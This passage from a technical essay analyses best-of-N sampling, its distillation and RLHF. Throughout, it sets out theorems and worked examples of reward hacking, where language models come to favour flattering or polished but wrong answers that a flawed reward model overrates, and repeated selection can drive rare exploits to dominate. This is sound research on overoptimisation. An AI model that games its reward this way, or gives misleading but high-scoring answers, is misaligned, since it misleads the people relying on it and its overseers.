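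Real language models have finitely many answers of any given length, so the same answer can come up more than once among the $N$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that best-of-N then returns $y$ with probability exactly $F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$, where $F^-(y)$ is the share of answers that score strictly lower. They prove that $\log N-(N-1)/N$ is then only an upper bound on the KL divergence, although many earlier papers had treated it as exact. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. Best-of-N returns the worse one with probability $1/2^N$, and the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$ (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases.

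The correction hardly matters for long answers. If no single answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, which is about 0.0005 nats for $N=16$ and $\delta$ of one in a million. The error can be large for yes-or-no questions or short arithmetic problems. The formula then overstates how far best-of-N has drifted, which biases a comparison with RLHF at equal KL divergence against best-of-N.

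### Best-of-N as RLHF with a different reward

The best-of-N formula also explains the equivalence with RLHF that Sessa and colleagues proved. In the ideal RLHF policy's weights, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, put $\log F(y)$ in place of the reward and $1/(N-1)$ in place of $\beta$, and the exponential becomes

$$\exp\big((N-1)\log F(y)\big) = F(y)^{N-1}$$

The average of $F^{N-1}$ over the reference model's answers is $1/N$, so multiplying by $N$ makes the probabilities add up to one and gives exactly the best-of-N distribution. Best-of-2 corresponds to $\beta=1$ and best-of-16 to $\beta=0.067$. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) adds that the two methods agree at both extremes. They return to the reference model as $N$ falls to 1 or $\beta$ grows without limit, and produce only the top-scoring answer as $N$ grows without limit or $\beta$ shrinks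 to zero.

Because $F$ depends only on rank, Amini and colleagues suggest that the method may be less sensitive to outliers, which fits the cap derived above. The ranking still comes from the reward model, however. An answer that is at the median by true reward but at the very top of the proxy ranking becomes $2^{N-1}$ times as likely as it would be if best-of-N ranked by true reward, a factor of 8 at $N=4$ and 32,768 at $N=16$. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, find the same exponential pattern in RLHF. Training on a flawed reward instead of the true one multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(\text{error}/\beta)$, before rescaling, so a one-point error gives a factor of 7.4 at $\beta=0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. The error is a difference between scores in RLHF and between log quantiles in best-of-N, but both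 methods amplify it more as optimisation increases.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that averaging many reward models closes the gap in RLHF, provided the models are right on average. If every model has learned from the same raters to reward flattery, neither averaging the models nor replacing scores with ranks would remove that bias, because they all share it.

### What it means to call best-of-N optimal

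Several papers describe best-of-N as optimal or nearly so, which seems to favour distilling it. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the policy with the highest win rate against the reference model for a given KL divergence. An answer's chance of beating a random reference answer is its quantile $F(y)$, so this is RLHF with $F$ as the reward. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{cF(y)}$, where a larger $c$ allows more drift from the reference model. At the same KL divergence, best-of-N comes within one percentage point of this policy's win rate for every $N$. The gap is widest at $N=2$, where best-of-N wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy about 67.6%.

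Gui and colleagues see a further advantage in best-of-N, because $N$ limits the KL divergence in advance, without an estimate. RLHF has to estimate the divergence from samples, and the policy can exploit errors in that estimate much as it exploits errors in the reward model. They also warn that KL divergence is a poor measure of the changes readers notice. In their experiments, answer length varied widely in ways that the measured divergence did not reflect.

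Win rate ignores how much better the winner is. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, at Apple, worked out the corresponding limit for the average reward, which is what RLHF maximises. For the ideal policy $\pi^*$, $\log[\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$ equals $r(y)/\beta$ minus a constant. Averaging this over $\pi^*$, averaging it again over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\Big]$$

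The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which measures distance in both directions. No policy with the same KL divergence from the reference model can gain more reward. A few thousand answers from the reference model are enough to estimate the gain before any training.

The Apple researchers compared this frontier with actual methods on two tasks. They used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. Best-of-N lay on or near the frontier for $N$ from 1 to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, fell well below it, even though the researchers picked the best run from an extensive sweep of settings.

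The reward on this frontier is the score that the method optimises. A method on the frontier gets the highest possible score for its drift, whether that score comes from better answers or from exploits. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* raises the same concern about earlier optimality results, noting that best-of-N's effectiveness depends critically on the proxy's quality.

Because best-of-N is near the frontier, it is also close to the ideal RLHF policy. A policy's shortfall on the KL-penalised objective equals $\beta$ times its KL divergence from that ideal policy. Suppose that at $\beta=0.5$ best-of-N has the same KL divergence from the starting model as the ideal policy, but its average reward is 0.01 lower. The two policies are then only 0.02 nats apart, so their shares of hacked answers can differ by at most ten percentage points. With a smaller $\beta$, the same reward gap would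 allow a larger difference.

The earlier example, in which 1% of answers flattered the user and wrongly scored 10, shows the opposite case. Best-of-4 drifted 0.46 nats to reach an average score of 1.3, while the ideal RLHF policy reached the same score with only 0.10 nats. Best-of-4 was far from the frontier because it seldom found the overrated answers, which is also why it flattered less. Where best-of-N is close to optimal for the proxy, it can have little advantage over ideal RLHF in avoiding hacking. It may still have an advantage over PPO in practice, since PPO drifts further for the same score.

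### Imitation losses, and one that is reinforcement learning

A student can match the best-of-N distribution in more than one way. The simplest is to minimise the forward KL divergence, which averages over the winners:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N\|\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_N}\big[\log\pi_N(y) - \log\pi(y)\big]$$

Training cannot change the term $\log\pi_N(y)$, so minimizing the loss is the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the best-of-N winners. Gui and colleagues note that with unlimited data and a flexible enough student, the loss is lowest when the student matches the best-of-N distribution exactly.

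The backward KL divergence averages over the student's own answers instead. Substituting the formula for $\pi_N$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_N) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log F(y)\big] - \log N$$

Minimising this means maximising the average log quantile minus a KL penalty, which is the RLHF objective with the substituted reward. The training step is also a policy gradient. The student writes an answer, the reward model scores it, comparing that score with the scores of some reference answers gives an estimate of its quantile, and the update raises or lowers the answer's probability accordingly. Amini and colleagues train their student this way with PPO, so a developer who adopts their method changes the reward but still uses reinforcement learning.

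A perfect student would learn the same distribution under either loss, but an imperfect one makes different mistakes under each. Suppose 10% of the winners contain an exploit. A student that never produced the exploit but otherwise matched the winners would have a backward divergence of only 0.11 nats but an infinite forward divergence. Fine-tuning on winners minimizes the forward divergence, so it pushes the student to reproduce every kind of winner, including a hacked minority. The backward loss lets the student drop that minority for a small penalty. This helps when the exploits are the minority, but if they make up 90% of the winners, the student can drop the good answers for the same small penalty.

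The backward loss also removes a safeguard, because the reward model must score the student's answers and not only the reference model's. It may overrate an unfamiliar answer enough to rank it above every reference answer, and then only the KL penalty discourages the student from writing more answers like it.

BOND's two losses are the forward and backward divergences, and their weighted sum is a generalised Jeffreys divergence. In the version used for Google's Gemma models, each training step draws one answer from the student and two from an anchor, a slowly moving average of the student's past versions. The student imitates the better anchor answer. Its own answer gets a reward of −log 16 (about −2.77) if it scores below both anchor answers and 0 otherwise. Sessa and colleagues chose this value so that an answer at the anchor's median gets the right reward on average.

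This reward still emphasizes avoiding bad answers, because an answer that scores far above both anchors earns no more than one that scores between them. But the anchor follows the student, so the standard keeps rising. The process does not settle at a fixed $N$, and in the Gemma runs both the reward and the KL divergence kept increasing during training. The developer has to decide when to stop, as with PPO.

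### Fine-tuning on winners as a restrained form of reinforcement learning

Even plain fine-tuning has a formal link to reinforcement learning. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from the average reward $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]$ for a reward $R$ that is never negative. They rewrite it as an average over the reference model's answers and apply the inequality $x \ge 1+\log x$:

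$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}R(y)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(y)\log\pi(y)\big] + \text{constant}$$

If $R$ is 1 for answers that pass a filter and 0 for the rest, the right-hand side is the fine-tuning objective on the filtered data, up to a constant factor. Fine-tuning therefore raises a lower bound on the reward that reinforcement learning would maximise directly. Qin and Springenberg say that this link goes back to an older method called reward-weighted regression, but that people training large models have made little use of it.

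Whether best-of-N keeps an answer depends on the other answers sampled with it, so it is not quite a filter of this kind. The argument still works if $R$ is the chance that an answer outscores $N-1$ others from the reference model, which is $F^{N-1}$. Fine-tuning on the winners raises a lower bound on the student's chance of outscoring those others under the reward model. At $N=4$, the reference model outscores three others 25% of the time, and a student that copies best-of-4 perfectly does so 57% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the same reward and no KL penalty would push the figure towards 100% by training the model to always give the top-ranked answer.

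So imitation optimizes for the same score but stops earlier. The bound is exact when the student equals the reference model and loosens as the student moves away from it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (2025)* also describes how training only on successes encourages a model to stay close to the distribution that produced the data, which limits its progress until someone draws new samples from the model.

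The restraint has a drawback, so researchers try to remove it. Qin and Springenberg propose reweighting the kept examples during training, which tightens the bound and brings fine-tuning closer to reinforcement learning. They report better results on mathematics problems, where success is easy to check. With a flawed reward model, a tighter bound would also bring the student closer to producing whatever that model scores highly. Expert iteration removes the restraint more simply, by sampling again.

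### Why a second round multiplies N

The winner of best-of-N lands at or below quantile $u$ with probability $u^N$. If a perfect student draws $N$ answers of its own, all of them land at or below $u$ with probability

$$\big(u^N\big)^N = u^{N^2}$$

Applying best-of-$N$ to a model that exactly copies best-of-$N$ gives the distribution of best-of-$N^2$ from the original reference model, and $k$ rounds give best-of-$N^k$. With best-of-4, the KL divergence from the original model is therefore 0.64 nats after one round, then 1.84, 3.17 and 4.55, as in the KL table. Each later round adds nearly $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats. The maximum frequency of a rare exploit also rises, from four times its original frequency after one round to 256 times after four.

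Four rounds of best-of-4 need only sixteen samples per prompt in total, against 256 for a single round of the same strength, which is why developers iterate. A small $N$ in each round is therefore a poor guide to the total optimisation. The identity assumes that each student copies its teacher perfectly and that the reward model stays the same. Fresh human comparisons between rounds could change the reward model's ranking, so that the identity no longer holds.

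### A worked example

Suppose a reference model gives three kinds of answer to a prompt. Half are sound, with a proxy reward of 0.6 and a true reward of 1. Another 10% are polished but wrong, with a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 0. The remaining 40% are poor and score 0.2 on both. The reward model scores the poor answers correctly but ranks the polished ones above the sound ones.

Best-of-N returns a poor answer only if all $N$ samples are poor, which has probability $0.4^N$. It returns a sound answer if no sample is polished and at least one is sound, with probability $0.9^N-0.4^N$. Otherwise it returns a polished answer.

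| N | Polished but wrong | Sound | Poor | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 19% | 65% | 16% | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 34% | 63% | 3% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 57% | 43% | under 1% | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 81% | 19% | under 1% | 0.84 | 0.19 |

At $N=2$, the share of polished but wrong answers has nearly doubled, so reward hacking has already begun. The average true reward still rises because selection removes poor answers faster than it adds polished but wrong ones. Beyond $N=2$, few poor answers remain to remove, and overoptimisation begins.

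Suppose a developer distils best-of-4 into a student that copies it perfectly. The student gives a wrong answer 34% of the time, with one sample and no search. Its average true reward is 0.64, up from the reference model's 0.58, so the developer runs a second round of best-of-4 and distillation. The probability that all four of the student's samples avoid the polished wrong answers is $0.656^4$, or 19%, so the new student matches the row for $N=16$. Between the first student and the second, the proxy reward rises from 0.69 to 0.84 while the true reward falls from 0.64 to 0.19. Every update was next-token training on answers that the previous model could already write, so this example refutes the strong form of the claim.

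The weak form of the claim has more support here. Best-of-4 has a true reward of 0.64, while the ideal RLHF policy with the same proxy reward has 0.54. No choice of $\beta$ gives RLHF a true reward above 0.62, while best-of-2 reaches 0.68. Best-of-16 has almost no advantage, with a true reward of 0.19 compared with 0.18 for RLHF at the same proxy reward.

But the result depends on how much the reward model overrates the polished answers. If it gave them 0.61 instead of 0.9, the ranking would not change, so best-of-4 would return the same answers and still have a true reward of 0.64. RLHF would favor polished answers over sound ones only slightly, and its true reward would be 0.81 at the same proxy reward as best-of-4. Best-of-N ignores the size of the lead, which limits the harm from a large scoring error but lets a small error do as much harm as a large one if it changes the order.

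## When selecting by a flawed score must backfire

In the three-answer example, stronger selection first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Several groups have proved when this can or must happen. Most of their theorems describe the distribution of the selected answers, so they also apply to a student that copies best-of-N perfectly.

### How rarely a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of available policies in opposite orders. With $J(\pi)$ for a policy's average reward, this means that policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exist for which

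$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if raising the average proxy reward can never lower the average true reward. This holds trivially if one reward is constant or if both rank all the policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only cases when the available policies include an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it.

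The proof is easiest to see for a single prompt. A policy is then a list of probabilities, one for each answer, and its average reward is the sum of those probabilities weighted by each answer's reward. The true reward and the flawed score give two such sums. Unless their weights are the same, up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, some small shift of probability raises one sum and lowers the other.

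A reward model can favour a worse policy even if it ranks every answer correctly. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, and the reward model gives them proxy rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1. A policy that always gives the middle answer earns a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 0.4. A policy that gives the worst and best answers half the time each averages 0.5 on both. Training on the proxy would favour the second policy, although its true reward is lower.

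Best-of-N avoids this particular failure because its policies form a sequence, one for each $N$, rather than an open set. The average proxy reward rises along the sequence, so the rewards are hackable there only if the true reward falls at some point. If the reward model ranks every answer correctly, a larger $N$ also moves the winner up the true ranking, so the true reward never falls. The theorem does not settle what happens when the ranking contains errors.

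Skalse and colleagues also show that any finite set of policies has a useful unhackable proxy. They start from the true reward and gradually change it towards one that reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. Just before the ranking reverses, the two policies tie, so the proxy no longer distinguishes them but has not reversed any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this result, which fails when every policy is a mixture of the same two.

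A safe proxy therefore exists, but a developer may not find it. In Skalse and colleagues' example, a robot cleans three equally valuable rooms. Rewarding it only for the attic and bedroom is safe, but rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, but they call their definition "arguably too strict". The definition counts any reversed pair, even one that training would be unlikely to encounter.

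### When quality must rise and then fall

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study what happens along the best-of-N sequence. Let $t(u)$ be the average true reward of the reference model's answers at proxy quantile $u$. The average true reward of the winners is then

$$f(N) = \int_0^1 t(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

Their theorem covers best-of-N and other methods in which a stronger setting steadily shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers. Under these methods, $f$ changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward. They call this result the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it allows four shapes: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise.

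The formula for $f$ shows when the true reward must rise and then fall as $N$ grows. The gain from best-of-2, $f(2)-f(1)$, equals twice the covariance between the true reward and the proxy quantile, so best-of-2 beats a single sample exactly when better answers tend to rank higher. As $N$ grows, $f$ approaches the true reward at the top of the proxy ranking. If best-of-2 helps but the top-ranked answers are worse than the answers it picks on average, the true reward must rise and later fall.

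The proof relies on the fact that these shifts in probability cannot make $f$ switch between rising and falling more times than $t$ does. The argument works if $t$ rises to a single peak and then falls. The claim for any bounded true reward is too strong, because the proof applies this property to a function that changes with $N$.

Accuracy can fall as $N$ grows and later recover. Suppose answers are correct if their scores rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1%, and wrong otherwise. The highest-scoring of $N$ answers is then correct 41% of the time at $N=1$, 63% at $N=4$, 29% at $N=24$ and 92% at $N=256$.

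Khalaf and colleagues use the single-peak result to choose $N$. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true scores, perhaps from a stronger but more expensive judge. It converts the proxy scores to quantiles and then finds the $N$ at which the slope of $f$ is zero:

$$\int_0^1 t(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

For example, let $t(u)=u-u^{16}$. The true reward then rises up to the 83rd percentile of the proxy ranking and falls to zero at the top. The integral for $f$ gives $N/(N+1)-N/(N+16)$, which peaks at $N=4$. The expected true reward rises from 0.44 with one sample to 0.60 at $N=4$, returns to 0.44 at $N=16$, and drops to 0.18 at $N=64$.

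A student that copied best-of-4 perfectly would score 0.60. A second round of best-of-4 on that student would be equivalent to best-of-16 and cancel the whole improvement. The stopping point therefore limits the product of the $N$s over all rounds, and a developer who has reached it in one round should not run another with the same reward model.

To test hedging, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy misleading only among the highest-scoring ones. They compared best-of-N with a softer version that picks randomly among the $N$ answers, favouring high scores. Even when the proxy was misleading only in the top 5%, the softer version, properly tuned, achieved about 10% more true reward once $N$ reached about 50. Because they designed the error, the experiment shows how much hedging can help but not how often such errors occur.

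They also propose drawing $N$ at random from a Poisson distribution. If the proxy scores are spread evenly, the KL divergence of the winners' distribution is then within 0.007 nats of that of the ideal RLHF policy with the same average score. Imitating those winners would produce a student very close to an RLHF policy without policy-gradient training, but the student would be just as exposed to the reward model's errors.

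### How a small average error grows under selection

HedgeTune needs true scores, which are often unavailable. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask what a developer can guarantee knowing only the reward model's average error. They measure this error as $\varepsilon$, the square root of the mean squared difference between the proxy and true rewards over the reference model's answers.

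The error among the winners can be much larger, because best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile $u$ by $Nu^{N-1}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error among the winners is at most $\varepsilon$ times the square root of the average squared multiplier:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_N}\big|r_{\text{proxy}}-r_{\text{true}}\big| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\sqrt{\int_0^1 \big(Nu^{N-1}\big)^2 du} \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{N}{\sqrt{2N-1}} \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

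Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers are worthless but get the top score of 1, and the reward model scores all the others correctly. The root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ is then 0.1. Best-of-16 returns a worthless answer 15% of the time. Best-of-100 returns one 63% of the time, which is close to the bound of 71%.

Too small an $N$ has its own cost, since good answers may not appear among the samples. Huang and colleagues compare best-of-N with any better policy $\pi^*$ that a developer might hope to match. They measure how well the reference model covers that policy by

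$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

If $\pi^*$ gives only answers from a set that the reference model produces one time in fifty, in their original proportions, then $C$ is 50. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, they prove that best-of-N falls short of $\pi^*$ in true reward by at most

$$\frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

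provided $N$ is large enough relative to $C$. A larger $N$ shrinks the first term, the risk of missing good answers, and increases the second, the risk of selecting errors. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss really does grow like $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, so a better proof could not remove that term.

No method that only samples and scores answers can guarantee a shortfall much below $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. Best-of-N can do worse than this limit even with the best $N$, because its worst-case shortfall shrinks only like $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, that is about 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-N nearly matches the limit if no answer is many times likelier under $\pi^*$ than under the reference model, but Huang and colleagues expect this condition to be rare.

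Distillation makes the choice of $N$ harder to correct. Huang and colleagues point out that the $N$ at which overoptimisation begins may vary by prompt and be impossible to know. Someone running best-of-N can lower $N$ for a troublesome prompt, but a distilled student has already learned from the $N$ the developer used in training.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to this way of measuring success. Doubling every proxy score changes $\varepsilon$ but not which answer wins, and developers usually learn rewards from comparisons, which give only the order of the answers. They therefore measure success by win rate against the reference model, and error by $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the share of random pairs of reference answers that the proxy puts in the wrong order. A pair counts as half an error if the proxy or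 the true reward, but not both, scores its answers equally.

Under these measures, they prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. But too large an $N$ still leads to reward hacking. No answer becomes more than $N$ times as likely among the winners, so wrongly ordered pairs can inflate the proxy win rate by at most $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$. The true win rate is then at least

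$$\frac{N}{N+1} - N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$$

If the proxy misorders 1% of pairs, best-of-N's guaranteed minimum win rate peaks at 81% when $N=9$, then falls to 78% at $N=16$ and 34% at $N=64$.

The guarantee is better than a coin toss only if the proxy misorders fewer than one pair in twelve. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that disagreed with raters on about 28% of pairs, though partly because the raters' choices were noisy. The guarantee may therefore be of no use for a model like that. Best-of-N could still work well with it, because a worst-case bound assumes that the errors fall where they are most likely to affect selection.

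### Selection rules that do not get worse with N

In best-of-N, $N$ controls both how many answers the developer searches and how heavily the selection relies on the reward model. Separating the two lets the developer search more answers without relying more heavily on the score.

Huang and colleagues do this with an algorithm called inference-time pessimism. It aims for a fixed distribution:

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{r_{\text{proxy}}(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

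Answers that score below the cut-off $\lambda$ get a multiplier of zero, and the multiplier for the rest increases linearly with the score. This is the ideal policy for RLHF with a different penalty, the $\chi^2$-divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than KL divergence does. The algorithm estimates $\lambda$ from one batch of $N$ answers. It then goes through a second batch, accepts each answer with probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts.

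More samples make the output follow this distribution more closely but do not change the target. With a suitable $\beta$, the shortfall reaches the $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ limit and the guarantee doesn't weaken as $N$ grows. Performance can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level. The best $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which developers seldom know, and the method needs more samples than tuned best-of-N. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, the theory suggests about 1,000 samples instead of 100, ignoring constants and the effect of coverage. Sriraman and Block note that tuned best-of-N mostly did better in the earlier paper's experiments.

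Their simpler alternative is to draw $N$ answers and return a random one from the top $1/M$ by score. With $M=4$ and a large $N$, no answer becomes more than about four times as likely as it was before selection, however many samples the developer draws. Skalse and colleagues list a similar rule, called a quantilizer, among the alternatives to maximising a reward.

The top-quarter rule wins 87.5% of the time by proxy reward, the same as best-of-7. It drifts further from the reference model (1.39 nats against 1.09), but it makes a rare exploit at most four times as likely, whereas best-of-7 can make it up to seven times as likely. The developer still has to choose $M$, and a poor choice brings back the trade-off that $N$ caused.

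Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that penalising distance from the reference distribution discourages unusual answers even when they are good. They subtract a separate penalty from each answer's score. The penalty is based on the error of a small network trained on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. A large error suggests that the answer is unfamiliar and its score unreliable.

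Yu and colleagues tested this on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using training answers only from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Selection method | GSM8K, best accuracy and accuracy at N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best accuracy and accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
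| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K and much of it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, ignoring the reward model gave the best results, so using its scores did more harm than good. Yu and colleagues prove an advantage only in a simplified setting with linear rewards. The method needs an extra network and more computation for each answer, and it can only catch unusual exploits. If a tenth of the summaries include an invented picnic, the picnic is typical text, and the penalty would probably not lower the score of a summary that includes it.

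Xu and colleagues make the reward model itself pessimistic by retraining it to give best-of-N winners low scores relative to a reference policy, while still predicting the human comparisons. They prove that best-of-N with the new reward model performs about as well as with any other reward model, provided that the preference data cover the answers that other model would select. This condition is needed because comparisons cannot reveal errors in answers that nobody compared. On the Reddit summaries, best-of-N's win rate against human-written ones rose from 32.0% to 39.2% with the new reward model.

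A developer could distil the outputs these rules select instead of ordinary best-of-N winners. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling to Mitigate Reward Hacking for Language Model Alignment* offers some evidence that this helps. A model trained by DPO on pairs selected with a penalty for diverging from the reference model outperformed one trained on pairs from plain best-of-N.

### When a few errors are enormous

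The average error can also be small even when a few errors are enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and examine how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. The error has a heavy tail if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error has a heavy tail, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The policy gives wildly overrated answers more often, but still rarely. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so one answer in a trillion has an error above a million. Answers above that level have an average error of two million, so a policy that gives them once in 100,000 replies gains about 20 points of proxy reward on average, with a KL divergence of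 only 0.00015 nats. The other 99,999 replies are the same as before, so the true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They also prove that weakening the KL penalty instead raises the ideal RLHF policy's true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper bound, the error is independent of it, and both have light tails.

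None of these results is about best-of-N, which cannot use the low-divergence strategy that defeats the KL penalty. To make a one-in-a-trillion answer appear once in 100,000 replies, best-of-N would need at least ten million samples, and its divergence would be about 15 nats. Training a student on the log-quantile reward, as Amini and colleagues do, also caps the reward, because a log quantile can never exceed zero.

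Two further theorems extend to best-of-N at very large $N$. Kwa and colleagues consider random answers from the reference model whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of these answers returns to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. If the error is independent but has a sufficiently light tail, the average true reward grows without limit. In best-of-N, given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random reference answer that scores above it. The runner-up's score is therefore such a threshold, and it rises as $N$ grows. So with heavy-tailed, independent error, a student that copied best-of-N at a large enough $N$ would be hardly better than the reference model.

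The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails. The researchers used a reward model called Starling to score 16,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A model that gave the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward for about 13 nats of KL divergence.

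This makes catastrophic Goodhart less likely for such models, but their errors can still do harm. The hopeful results assume independence, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. In the three-answer example, every score lay between 0.2 and 0.9, yet strong selection still removed most of the true reward because the error was concentrated in the polished answers.

### What repeated selection converges to

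Expert iteration repeats selection, so a setting that is safe for one round may not be safe for many. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies generative models that train repeatedly on selected samples of their own output. It proves that if a reward guides the selection, this process drives the average reward to its maximum.

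For best-of-N, the result follows from the rule that $k$ perfect rounds equal one round of best-of-$N^k$. If the reference model gives the top-scoring answers with probability $p$, the student gives them after $k$ rounds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{N^k}$$

This approaches 1 for any p above zero. The loop therefore converges to whichever answer the selector scores highest among those the reference model could give.

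The danger can stay hidden for several rounds. If the top-scoring answer is an exploit that the reference model gives once in a million replies, five rounds of best-of-4 raise its frequency to only one in a thousand. After ten rounds it makes up 65% of the student's replies, and after eleven, 98%.

Noisy selection slows this down but eventually has the same result. Suppose 1% of answers contain an exploit worth one extra point, and in each round a selector chooses between two samples with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Answers with the exploit win only 73% of their comparisons with ordinary answers, but after twelve rounds they still make up more than half of all answers.

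A rule that is safe as $N$ grows may not be safe when applied repeatedly. Selecting the top quarter twice is the same as selecting the top sixteenth once. In the earlier example with $t(u)=u-u^{16}$, the true reward changes as follows.

| Rounds completed | Best-of-4 in each round | Random answer from the top quarter in each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
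| 3 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Mixing in unselected data can stop the collapse. Suppose each round's training set combines best-of-4 winners with fresh answers from the original reference model, and 1% of those fresh answers contain an exploit that always wins. If half the data are winners, the exploit's share settles at about 46%. If only a fifth are winners, it settles at about 3%. A rare exploit stays rare when the share of winners multiplied by $N$ is below one, because the fresh data then dilute the exploit faster than selection multiplies it. The same dilution also slows the spread of rare good answers, so the developer gives up some of the improvement from selection.

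## The argument that selection keeps correlations which reinforcement learning breaks

The theorems describe the answers that an ideal policy or a perfect student would give, but not how training changes a model. The best informal argument for selection over reinforcement learning concerns those changes. It appeared in the comments on a December 2022 forum post in which Buck Shlegeris wrote that RLHF did not seem worse than prompting a model or filtering its outputs, and that he had heard no compelling argument that it was.

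### Davidad's four steps

Davidad replied with a four-step argument. Human feedback is systematically wrong because raters prefer an impressive made-up answer to "I don't know". A model trained to predict human text still learns that looking right correlates with being right, since text that looks well reasoned also tends to be coherent and to agree with other sources. Reinforcement learning breaks this correlation because it pushes the model to look right by whatever means work. Filtering finished answers preserves the correlation, so an answer that passes is more likely to have the quality the raters thought they were choosing.

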